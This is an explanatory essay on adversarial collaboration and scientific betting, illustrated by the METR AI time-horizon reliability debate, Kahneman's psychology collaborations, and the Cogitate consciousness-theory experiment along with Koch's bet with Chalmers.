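# Settling empirical disputes about AI reliability with adversarial collaboration and bets

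## How joint experiments and bets are meant to settle a dispute

Adversarial collaboration and formal betting are methods for settling factual disagreements. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together, agree beforehand what each result would mean, and report the results together. In a formal bet, they write down a prediction and the rules for judging it, and whoever is wrong pays. Scientists used both methods before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. They suit the field because skeptics and optimists about AI performance often disagree about things that can be checked, such as whether a model can do a task, how reliably, and by when.

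One such disagreement arose in May 2026 over a graph. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the same software tasks to AI agents and skilled humans, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the humans take. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from this task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, with a horizon of about sixteen hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

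The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, since the model now solved nearly everything METR had prepared. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the result but replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos had used up the tasks only at the 50% level. He said that plenty of room remained at 80% and more at 95%, and that a graph based on succeeding half the time does not address reliable performance at all. The horizon at 80% was indeed much shorter, at three hours and six minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. But optimists could cite that number too, because it already matched the median prediction for the end of 2026.

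METR's position partly supports each of them. In a January note on the graph's limits, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate shorter tasks to AI, and that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Yet METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons are rising at very similar rates, and it expects the same for horizons at higher success rates. Marcus replies that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those horizons are rising as fast.

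In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, although the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's graph with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the one OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times Google's. A day earlier, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that progress was fast and getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed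 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Capability and reliability

Part of the dispute arises because people often confuse capability with reliability. Capability is what a model can do at least sometimes, under favorable conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds when someone asks it repeatedly, or on new cases. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try. In k tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1−(1−p)^k and every time with probability p^k. For p = 0.9 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is almost 100%, but the chance of succeeding all ten times is about 35%.

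| Success per try | At least once in 10 tries | Every time in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Evaluators write the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k tries as pass@k, and the chance that it succeeds every time as pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and pass^k as a pessimistic one, and notes that researchers too often report a success rate from a single run. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep the one that works, but a company whose agent issues refunds with nobody checking needs pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that zero observed successes do not imply a true probability of zero. A model with a 5% chance of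 success per try, for example, will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

The formulas hold for one task at a time, and an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose two models each succeed on 50% of all tries. The first always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^10 is 50%, while the second has an even chance on every task, so its pass^10 is 0.1%. Real models lie in between. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

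Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how consistently models complete the same task. They built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and had each model attempt every task 20 times. Programs checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of tries and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Most of its successes instead came from tasks it completed every time. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded on 51.70% of tries, completing 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. An optimist and a skeptic could therefore correctly cite 89% and 11% from the same 10,140 runs.

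People in a dispute can mean different things by "reliability." *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to cover consistent behavior, tolerance of altered conditions, failures that the agent can foresee, and limited harm when it fails. The paper scores consistency on a task as (2p−1)², where p is the agent's probability of success, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Someone who cites that finding need not be contradicting someone who cites rising success rates.

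### From disagreement to verdict

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended the method as an alternative to "angry science", his name for the usual exchange of hostile critiques and replies. He believed researchers working alone unknowingly choose experiments that favor their own theory. An opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to produce evidence against it.

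The two sides first look for a crux, a question whose answer would change what one or both of them believe about the larger dispute. In the dispute over METR's graph, a plausible crux is whether the 95% horizon is growing as fast as the 50% horizon. The two sides then need an operationalization, a measurable test that stands in for the general claim. For METR's graph, they would have to choose the tasks, the number of tries and the definition of success. They also choose an arbiter, a neutral person both trust to settle design disputes or judge the outcome. Before anyone sees data, each side commits in writing to a prediction and to what it would concede if the prediction failed. Publishing the predictions and the planned analysis at this point is called preregistration. The two sides then run the test and write one report, which can include any remaining disagreements. Under Kahneman's protocol,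 both parties accepted in advance that the first study would be inconclusive.

The design stage would be hard for this crux. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A bet requires less cooperation than a joint experiment. The economist Robin Hanson (1990) described the basic form in *Could Gambling Save Science*. Two people who disagree about whether it will rain next Monday put their bet in writing, and each gives $5 to a third person they both trust. On Tuesday, that person pays the $10 to whoever was right. A bet about AI needs more detailed resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won. Marcus, for instance, offered a "strong intuition" that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. His prediction is more specific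 than most commentators', but to turn it into a bet, he and an opponent would still have to agree on the version of the model, the deadline, who runs the benchmark, what happens if its makers revise it, and the stakes.

### What the odds and the result reveal

Unequal stakes let people bet on events that neither considers a coin toss. Suppose a bettor stakes s dollars against an opponent's t dollars and thinks the event has probability q. The bettor gains t with probability q and loses s with probability 1−q, for an average gain of qt − (1−q)s. The bettor breaks even when q = s/(s+t), which is the bettor's stake divided by the total pot. Hanson's example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed for decades after 1915. By offering to stake 1 against 4, Wegener would have declared that his theory had at least a 20% chance of vindication, and his opponents would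 have had to take the other side or let that estimate stand. When many people trade such bets in a market, the price shows their consensus at that moment. If a ticket that pays $10 for rain sells for $3.20, the consensus is a 32% chance of rain.

Accepting a bet shows only which side of the break-even point a person's probability is on. At Wegener's odds, someone who gives the theory a 21% chance and someone who gives it 99% would both take his side. If the two parties also state their probabilities, onlookers can work out how much the outcome should change their own views.

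Suppose one side said 75%, the other said 25%, and an onlooker trusted them equally. If the event happens, Bayes' rule gives the onlooker's new trust in the side that said 75%:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

If the event does not happen, the other side gains the same amount. The size of the shift depends on how far apart the two forecasts were and on how much the onlooker trusted each side beforehand. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, a neutral onlooker's trust moves only from 50% to 60%. An onlooker who began with 80% trust in the side that said 75% should still trust that side at 57% after the event fails to happen. A committed supporter can therefore stay on the same side after a single contrary result without any bad faith. Two independent results in a row favoring the same side, both forecast at 75% against 25%, would take a neutral onlooker to 90%.

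### The argument over betting

Hanson favored betting because he thought academics earn jobs and grants mainly "for telling a good story, rather than for being right", while someone who proves correct decades later gets little reward. In a bet, people who are wrong lose money, and those who were right against the majority win the most. He hoped that markets on disputed scientific questions would give journalists and governments a visible expert consensus that advocates could not easily distort.

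The economist Alex Tabarrok put the point more bluntly in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), after the public editor of The New York Times criticized Nate Silver, the paper's election forecaster, for offering to bet on his forecast. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok proposed that the paper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choosing the side at random and keeping it secret from him until after the election. This would have given Silver a reason to care about accuracy without giving him a reason to care who won. Writing at Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan defended bets as a good way to discover what people really think. His colleague Tyler Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan answered, also at Econlib, that it taxes only people who think out loud and then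 refuse to back down under constructive criticism. That seems a fair reply for someone who can easily retract a claim, but a weaker one for someone whose every passing remark draws a challenge. Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, sympathized with Cowen because well-known people must field so many challengers.

Bets are harder to interpret than their supporters suggest, because people can also use them to manage risk. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) objects that a sensible person judges a bet together with everything else they own. A programmer who fears losing work to AI might bet on rapid progress as insurance, even at odds that look poor on their own. Hanson described this kind of hedging as an advantage of his markets, since the founders of a cold fusion company could bet against cold fusion to protect themselves.

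Unequal wealth adds to the difficulty. Someone who has $10,000 and values each doubling of wealth equally must be about 63% sure of winning to stake $5,000 at even odds. Someone with $1 million and the same attitude to money need only be 50.1% sure. Small stakes remove most of this distortion, but they also remove most of the penalty for careless talk. Hanson suggested expecting stakes in proportion to a person's wealth and to "the fuss they are making".

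Delay also costs bettors money. If two people each lock up $100 for five years, and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, each gives up about $128 for a chance at $200. Each must therefore be at least 64% confident of winning to expect to break even. Two people who put the chance of an event at 60% and 40% disagree, but neither has a financial reason to bet. Hanson proposed that whoever holds the stakes invest them, and that bettors be allowed to sell their positions early, so that Wegener or his children could have collected something before the final verdict. In a private bet between two people, though, there is seldom anyone to sell to.

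Publicity has the opposite effect and draws people into bets they expect to lose. If the attention is worth $50 to someone who stakes $100 at even odds, the break-even probability drops from 50% to 25%. Hanson reported that Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of the weather, bet against a bookmaker to get publicity, which the bookmaker also wanted. Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month over six months, but the official British forecasters still declined to bet with him. A famous win does not settle the argument either. In the 1995 version of the paper, Hanson recalled that after Julian Simon won a bet against Paul Ehrlich over resource depletion, editorial writers challenged Simon to bet on a more meaningful indicator but would not put up money themselves. Ehrlich did not change his predictions.

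Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) made a different complaint about bets. It argued that only an experiment yields information about whether a hypothesis is true, and that most bettors will not have run one, so they add only their opinions. An adversarial collaboration produces new evidence, whereas bettors usually wait for someone else to produce it. Hanson did imagine a market that pays for research. In his example, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, buys bets on the strength of its secret result, publishes, and sells at a profit of $400,000. Actual bettors have more often relied on experiments already under way. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015) recounts how economists in Stockholm set up a market for betting on which psychology findings would fail to replicate, as part of a project already repeating the studies.

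## Adversarial collaborations in psychology

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people do better when they help set their own goals. Latham's experiments had found that this made little difference to commitment or performance, while Erez's had found that it mattered for both. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective by SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, they decided to put their reputations aside and resolve the dispute through joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

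Latham and Erez went through each other's studies and identified several differences in procedure. The most important was how the experimenter treated people who had no say in their goal. In Erez's laboratory the experimenter curtly told them what to achieve, while in Latham's the experimenter also gave them a reason. When Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) tested this difference, people who received a curt order did worse than people who had helped to set the goal, but people who received an order with a reason did about as well. Both laboratories' earlier results were real, but they had compared participation with two different kinds of order.

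Kahneman did not know about this work when he developed his own version of the method. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented adversarial collaboration as new. Locke corrected them, and a few months later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) conceding that the method, "though good, is not new."

### The Linda problem

The 2001 collaboration grew out of an experiment in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller." This is a conjunction error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the probability of "A and B" can never exceed the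 probability of A. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, since Linda seems more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink or disappear when people think about frequencies. He and Ralph Hertwig told participants that 200 women fit Linda's description, then asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. The error disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied that anyone who answers both questions can easily notice that one group contains the other. They put the questions to separate groups, and the group asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average estimate than the group asked about "bank tellers."

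Hertwig suspected that the word "and" had caused this. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, so some participants might have counted all bank tellers plus all feminists. In Munich, he asked groups of 30 students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average they estimated 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists," but 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement." Almost a third of the students who saw the "and" version asked, unprompted, which meaning he intended.

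Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled his participants. He also thought "who are" gave them too strong a hint. Hertwig therefore proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement," which became the key test. Hertwig predicted the conjunction effect would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted it would remain. Both expected it to disappear with "who are." Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

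In the first joint experiment, each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of these categories, and how many were high school teachers, an unrelated "filler" category. As Kahneman had predicted, "and are" produced as large an effect as "and." But "who are" also produced an effect, which neither man had expected. A parallel story about James, a bohemian college dropout who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no effect with any wording.

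The two men had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the filler, and the effect vanished for "and are" and "who are" but not for "and," as he had originally predicted. Kahneman used five fillers and had participants rank all the categories before estimating. With these changes, both "and" and "and are" produced the effect, for James as well as for Linda.

| Average estimate per 100 people like Linda | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, with ranking |
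|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Each man's own experiment had supported his view, and they interpreted the combined results differently. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected," because an unambiguous phrase had produced the same effect as "and" whenever fillers were present. He admitted that the result without fillers completely surprised him. He suggested that people think more analytically about a single item and so notice the restrictive wording of "and are," but acknowledged that he had devised this explanation afterward.

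Hertwig pointed out that the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 in his experiment to 14.3 in Kahneman's, while the estimate for "and are" barely changed. A researcher could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less than he had thought when fillers were present, but he still believed it explained the results when there were no fillers.

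They did agree that a filler leads people to compare the two categories. In the first joint experiment, about two-thirds of participants gave two numbers that added up to 100 without being told to. In Munich only a third had done so, which may be why "who are" had produced no effect there.

A later replication favored Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) again found the conjunction effect for Linda and no support for semantic ambiguity, according to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. But they found no effect for James, although Kahneman's 2001 experiment had found one, so the resemblance theory does not yet explain when the error occurs.

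### The protocol

Kahneman recalled that the project took a long time and was sometimes quite unpleasant, because he and Hertwig both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. They argued about exactly what each had predicted. They and Mellers published eight suggestions that they thought would have made the experience better.

Under this protocol, the arbiter records what each side predicted and how it would interpret a contrary result, so that nobody can misremember these later. The arbiter also controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. If the opponents still disagree at the end, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit they agreed on in advance. Everyone works to deadlines because, according to Mellers and colleagues, delay is likely to cause discord.

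Because both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, each can also propose another experiment based on what it understood only after seeing a result it disliked. Kahneman knew from earlier experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, how quickly a clever person can explain away such a result. Under this rule, that person can still offer the explanation but should then test it in a study that the opponent helps plan.

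Allowing another experiment makes the method fairer to a theory that has failed for some incidental reason, such as a badly chosen filler, but it also makes a clear verdict less likely. Hertwig could ask for another experiment, which a losing bettor cannot do, and his experiment revealed something that both men had missed. Mellers and colleagues argued that people should judge a collaboration by its surprising results and the new hypotheses it produces, and that the opponents need not end up agreeing. That standard suits researchers who want to understand a phenomenon, but it is less useful to someone who has to act on the answer. Kahneman said that all three of his collaborations involving experiments had "messy and incoherent results," with wrong predictions on both sides. This disappointed him at the time, but he later came to see it as desirable.

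### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last major collaboration had a much clearer result. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton had analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans, which asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt enjoyment or worry during a lot of it. Average happiness rose with income and then leveled off. The often-quoted threshold of $75,000 is only the midpoint of an income bracket that ran from $60,000 to $90,000.

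Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that happiness did not level off. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good." Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness.

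In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers set out to explain both findings, with Mellers as facilitator. The two opponents began by agreeing that Killingsworth had the better measure and that the leveling off in the Gallup data was real, which meant it had to be in Killingsworth's data too. They guessed that happiness leveled off only for an unhappy minority and kept rising with income for everyone else.

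A graph of averages cannot show such a group, so they ranked the people within each income bracket by happiness and compared people of the same rank across brackets. A person at the 15th percentile, for example, is happier than only 15% of people with similar incomes. They calculated separate slopes for incomes below and above $100,000, because the top of Kahneman and Deaton's bracket, $90,000, was worth about $97,000 after inflation. A higher slope means the same proportional increase in income goes with a larger gain in happiness.

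| Happiness percentile | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. At the 30th and 50th percentiles, it rose at about the same rate above $100,000 as below. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000, which the researchers had not anticipated. The evidence is much stronger for the leveling off than for this acceleration. The p-value for the change in slope was 0.0002 at the 15th percentile but 0.023 at the 85th. The researchers tested five percentiles, and five independent tests would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.023 about 11% of the time by chance.

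These patterns can cancel out in the average. Suppose that going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds three points to an unhappy person's happiness, two to an average person's and one to a happy person's, and that going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds zero, two and four. The average gain is two points for each doubling of income, so the averages lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income, even though the unhappy person stopped gaining at $100,000.

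Kahneman and Deaton had missed the gains of happier people because the Gallup questions they used were yes-or-no. At high incomes, the average score on the positive questions was already 89% of the maximum. Most people were giving the happiest answers available, so they could not report feeling even better. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a test of mental functioning that most elderly patients pass easily, which can measure how severe someone's dementia is but cannot rank healthy people by intelligence. Similarly, the Gallup questions measured unhappiness, and Kahneman and Deaton could correctly have concluded that unhappiness stops falling above a certain income. Killingsworth had looked only at averages and assumed that people at every level of happiness would follow the same trend.

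The collaboration explained the conflict without collecting new data. This made the idea quicker to test, but the explanation rests on the same participants as Killingsworth's original finding. Deaton did not take part, and the authors warn readers not to assume that he endorses their conclusions. They also credit luck, since the least happy 15 to 20% in one study matched the group that the Gallup questions had identified in the other.

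The dispute was over a small effect. The correlation between average happiness and log income was 0.09, and median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect as a weekend and less than a third the effect of a headache. Neither study followed people whose income changed, so the results do not show how much happier a raise would make someone.

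### Conservatism and belief updating

Agreeing on the numbers does not always settle the argument. Political psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, some say rigidity is about equal on both sides, and others say it is greatest at both extremes. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

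They first listed 44 ways psychologists had measured rigidity, then removed every measure that at least one team member considered flawed, biased or not really about rigidity. This left only one measure, how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. To find fair material, the team tested political statements and information sources on about 2,000 people, then chose pairs of statements that favored opposite sides and sources that liberals and conservatives trusted to a similar degree.

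In the two main studies, participants rated the accuracy of a statement from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it, and rated it again. One person might read that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers considered people less rigid the more their ratings rose. They preregistered both studies, and a moderator who had not helped design them analyzed the data from 6,181 people.

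Conservatives raised their ratings by an average of 17.7 points in the first study and 12.8 in the second, compared with 20.4 and 14.7 for liberals. Across both studies, a one standard deviation increase in self-described conservatism was associated with a decrease in updating of about one point or less, on a scale from −100 to 100. Political extremism had a slightly larger effect, between 1.0 and 1.5 points. People's views on specific social and economic issues had no significant linear relationship with updating.

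The team agreed on the size and direction of these effects. But they had deliberately not decided beforehand how large an effect had to be to matter, because they considered any cutoff arbitrary and planned to interpret the results together. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that each camp can therefore still claim support. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference ran in the same direction in both studies, while those who think the two sides are alike can say that a difference of one or two points is practically zero. The researchers could have agreed to treat anything under, say, three points as no difference. That rule would have been somewhat arbitrary, but it would have produced the clear verdict needed to settle a bet.

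Letting every opponent veto measures removed those that unfairly favored one side, but it may also have removed some that captured what one camp meant by rigidity. Bowes and colleagues accept that many experts may care more about rigidity as a lasting personality trait, and that other measures would almost certainly give different results. They think adversarial collaborations will tend to find small effects, which journals and universities reward less than large ones.

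### Using AI to design the test

Adversarial collaborations are still rare. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) listed just 17 that reported new findings, starting with the one by Latham, Erez and Locke, though their list is probably incomplete. Most participants they surveyed found the work harder than an ordinary project, often because agreeing on methods took so long.

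Language models may be able to do some of this work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt to resolve a dispute about how people perceive crowds. When people see a display of faces, they tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the same group is also a minority in their own community.

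The models extracted and organized the competing claims from the debate, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted experimental designs, which the human researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities, which let the researchers separate the effect of an ethnicity being rare in the display from the effect of it being rare in everyday life.

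Participants did exaggerate the share of minority faces, especially when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses. Mellers and her coauthors believe that AI can make collaboration easier and, by acting as an impartial observer, make it seem fairer to both sides. But they did not run a comparison without AI, so the camps might have moved just as close without it.

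## Two theories of consciousness: a joint experiment and a 25-year bet

Consciousness researchers have tried both methods. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years someone would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain. Twenty years later, Koch helped set up an adversarial collaboration between supporters of two theories about where in the brain consciousness arises. At a public event in New York on June 23, 2023, the collaborators presented their first results and Koch conceded the bet.

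Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s, starts from the fact that people process most information unconsciously. The theory holds that they become conscious of a picture when the brain broadcasts information about it widely enough for it to be used in decisions and learning, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, does much of this broadcasting. Dehaene therefore predicted a short burst of activity there, called ignition, when a picture appears, and another when it disappears.

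Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, started from features of experience, such as its unity, and asked what kind of physical system could have them. He concluded that the parts of such a system must affect one another so much that the whole is more than their sum. A quantity called phi measures how integrated the system is and, on this theory, how conscious it is. Tononi thinks the grid-like wiring of the sensory areas at the back of the brain fits this description best. He predicted that this "hot zone" would stay active, with its neurons firing in synchrony, for as long as a person sees a picture.

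### The Cogitate experiment

Earlier experiments had persuaded neither side. In many of them, people reported when they noticed a picture, and the front of the brain became active at that moment. Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the activity might come from reporting the picture rather than seeing it. Other researchers used eye movements instead of reports to work out what people were seeing. Their results tended to favor the back of the brain, but critics found flaws in that method too. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student in Tel Aviv, surveyed more than 400 published experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), he could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone.

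In March 2018, 14 people, including Dehaene, Tononi and Chalmers, met in Seattle to design a fairer test, with support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who belonged to neither camp, agreed to lead the project, and Kahneman advised them. Hakwan Lau also attended, as an advocate of higher-order theories, which hold that people consciously see something only if their brains also represent that they are seeing it. But nobody could find predictions that clearly separated his view from Dehaene's, so the organizers left higher-order theories for another collaboration.

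The team, called the Cogitate Consortium, showed volunteers series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Before each series, the researchers chose two targets, such as one woman's face and a vintage clock, and volunteers pressed a button when they saw either. Other faces and objects were then relevant to the task, because volunteers had to check whether they were targets, but letters and symbols were irrelevant. The targets changed between series, so the researchers could compare brain activity for the same kind of picture when people were looking for it and when they weren't.

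Varying how long an image stayed on the screen helped distinguish the theories' predictions about timing. If a face was shown for a second and a half, Dehaene expected the front of the brain to respond briefly at the start and again at the end, while Tononi expected the back to stay active throughout.

The researchers recorded brain activity from 256 volunteers in three ways (The New York Times, 2023). Some volunteers lay in fMRI scanners, which track blood flow and locate activity well but are too slow to follow brief bursts of it. Others had magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is faster but less precise about location. The rest were patients preparing for epilepsy surgery, who had electrodes inside their brains.

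Both camps agreed beforehand on what each result would mean. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), four months before the New York event. The people running the tests were supposed to favor neither theory, but the list of contributions in ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) contains one exception. Melanie Boly, one of three people who represented integrated information theory, also led the Wisconsin site that recorded from epilepsy patients, but a researcher at New York University analyzed those recordings for synchrony, the measure that mattered most to her theory.

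### What passed and what failed

| What the researchers looked for | Global workspace theory (front of the brain) | Integrated information theory (back of the brain) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the picture | Found for its category, but weaker for its orientation | Found for both |
| Timing of activity | Burst when the picture appeared, but none when it disappeared | Activity lasted as long as the picture |
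| Communication between areas | Found in some analyses | No sustained synchrony |

For the first prediction, the researchers used software to decode what a volunteer was looking at from brain activity alone. Both theories did well when the software only had to identify the category, such as a face or an object. Integrated information theory did better when the software had to identify which way the object was facing. People are usually conscious of more than an object's category, so if the front of the brain broadcasts everything a person consciously sees, it should carry information about orientation too.

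On timing, the missing second burst was the most serious failure for global workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that a missed signal, a common explanation for such results, can't account for this one, because other parts of the brain responded clearly when pictures disappeared, and the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared. Integrated information theory passed the timing part of the test.

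Tononi's theory failed the test of communication between brain areas. It requires areas at the back of the brain to work as one system, so he predicted that their neurons would stay in synchrony, but they did not. Global workspace theory did better on this test, though only some analyses supported it.

In New York, the organizers showed the results on a giant chart, with green for success and red for failure. Integrated information theory had slightly more green, and the audience reacted as if it had won. Boly said that the back of the brain was sufficient for consciousness and that global broadcasting was unnecessary. That claim went further than the results, because the experiment recorded which brain areas were active while people saw pictures but did not show whether people could have seen the pictures without the front of the brain.

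Dehaene was also pleased. He was most interested in whether pictures irrelevant to the task would still cause ignition at the front of the brain. They did, which weakens the old objection that such activity comes only from participants reporting what they see.

Each side also had an explanation for its own failure, as Kahneman had warned the project leaders it would. Boly said the lack of synchrony might be due to "sampling limitations." That is plausible, since the electrodes reached only some parts of each patient's brain, but her side had accepted the measure in advance, when it could have foreseen this problem. Dehaene suspected that volunteers' minds had wandered before the picture disappeared, so that nothing was left in the workspace to clear. The volunteers had no task that would have shown whether he was right. If he was right, the back of the brain stayed active after people had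 stopped being conscious of the picture, so integrated information theory's best result would no longer support it.

The consortium declined to name a winner. In its April 2025 *Nature* paper, it concluded that the results matched some predictions of each theory "while substantially challenging key tenets of both," as the neuroscientist Anil Seth quoted the paper in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025).

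Counting green marks was a poor way to choose between the theories, because some predictions were much safer than others. Scientists already knew that the back of the brain processes vision, so finding information about faces there was unsurprising. Suppose integrated information theory gave that result a 95% chance and a rival gave it 90%. After seeing the result, someone who had considered the two theories equally likely would move only from 50% to 51% in favor of integrated information theory. Dehaene complained that his rivals had faced easier tests and that nobody had tested the mathematical core of their theory. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that evidence for consciousness in the back of the brain doesn't specifically support integrated information theory, since other theories also place consciousness there.

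Seth agreed that the predictions did not test the core claims of either theory. He thought this was a pity but unavoidable if the theories were to be compared at all, because they start from such different assumptions. Olivia Carter, a psychologist and former president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, went further, saying that they were "testing totally different things." In her view, integrated information theory is about what an experience is like, while global workspace theory is more about attention and working memory. If she is right, better brain recordings would not have resolved the disagreement.

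### The pseudoscience letter

*Nature* had asked Lau to review the paper. In July 2023, he wrote that the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction, according to The New York Times (2025). He posted his review online in August and then helped write an open letter against integrated information theory. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported that 124 scholars had signed the letter when it appeared on September 15.

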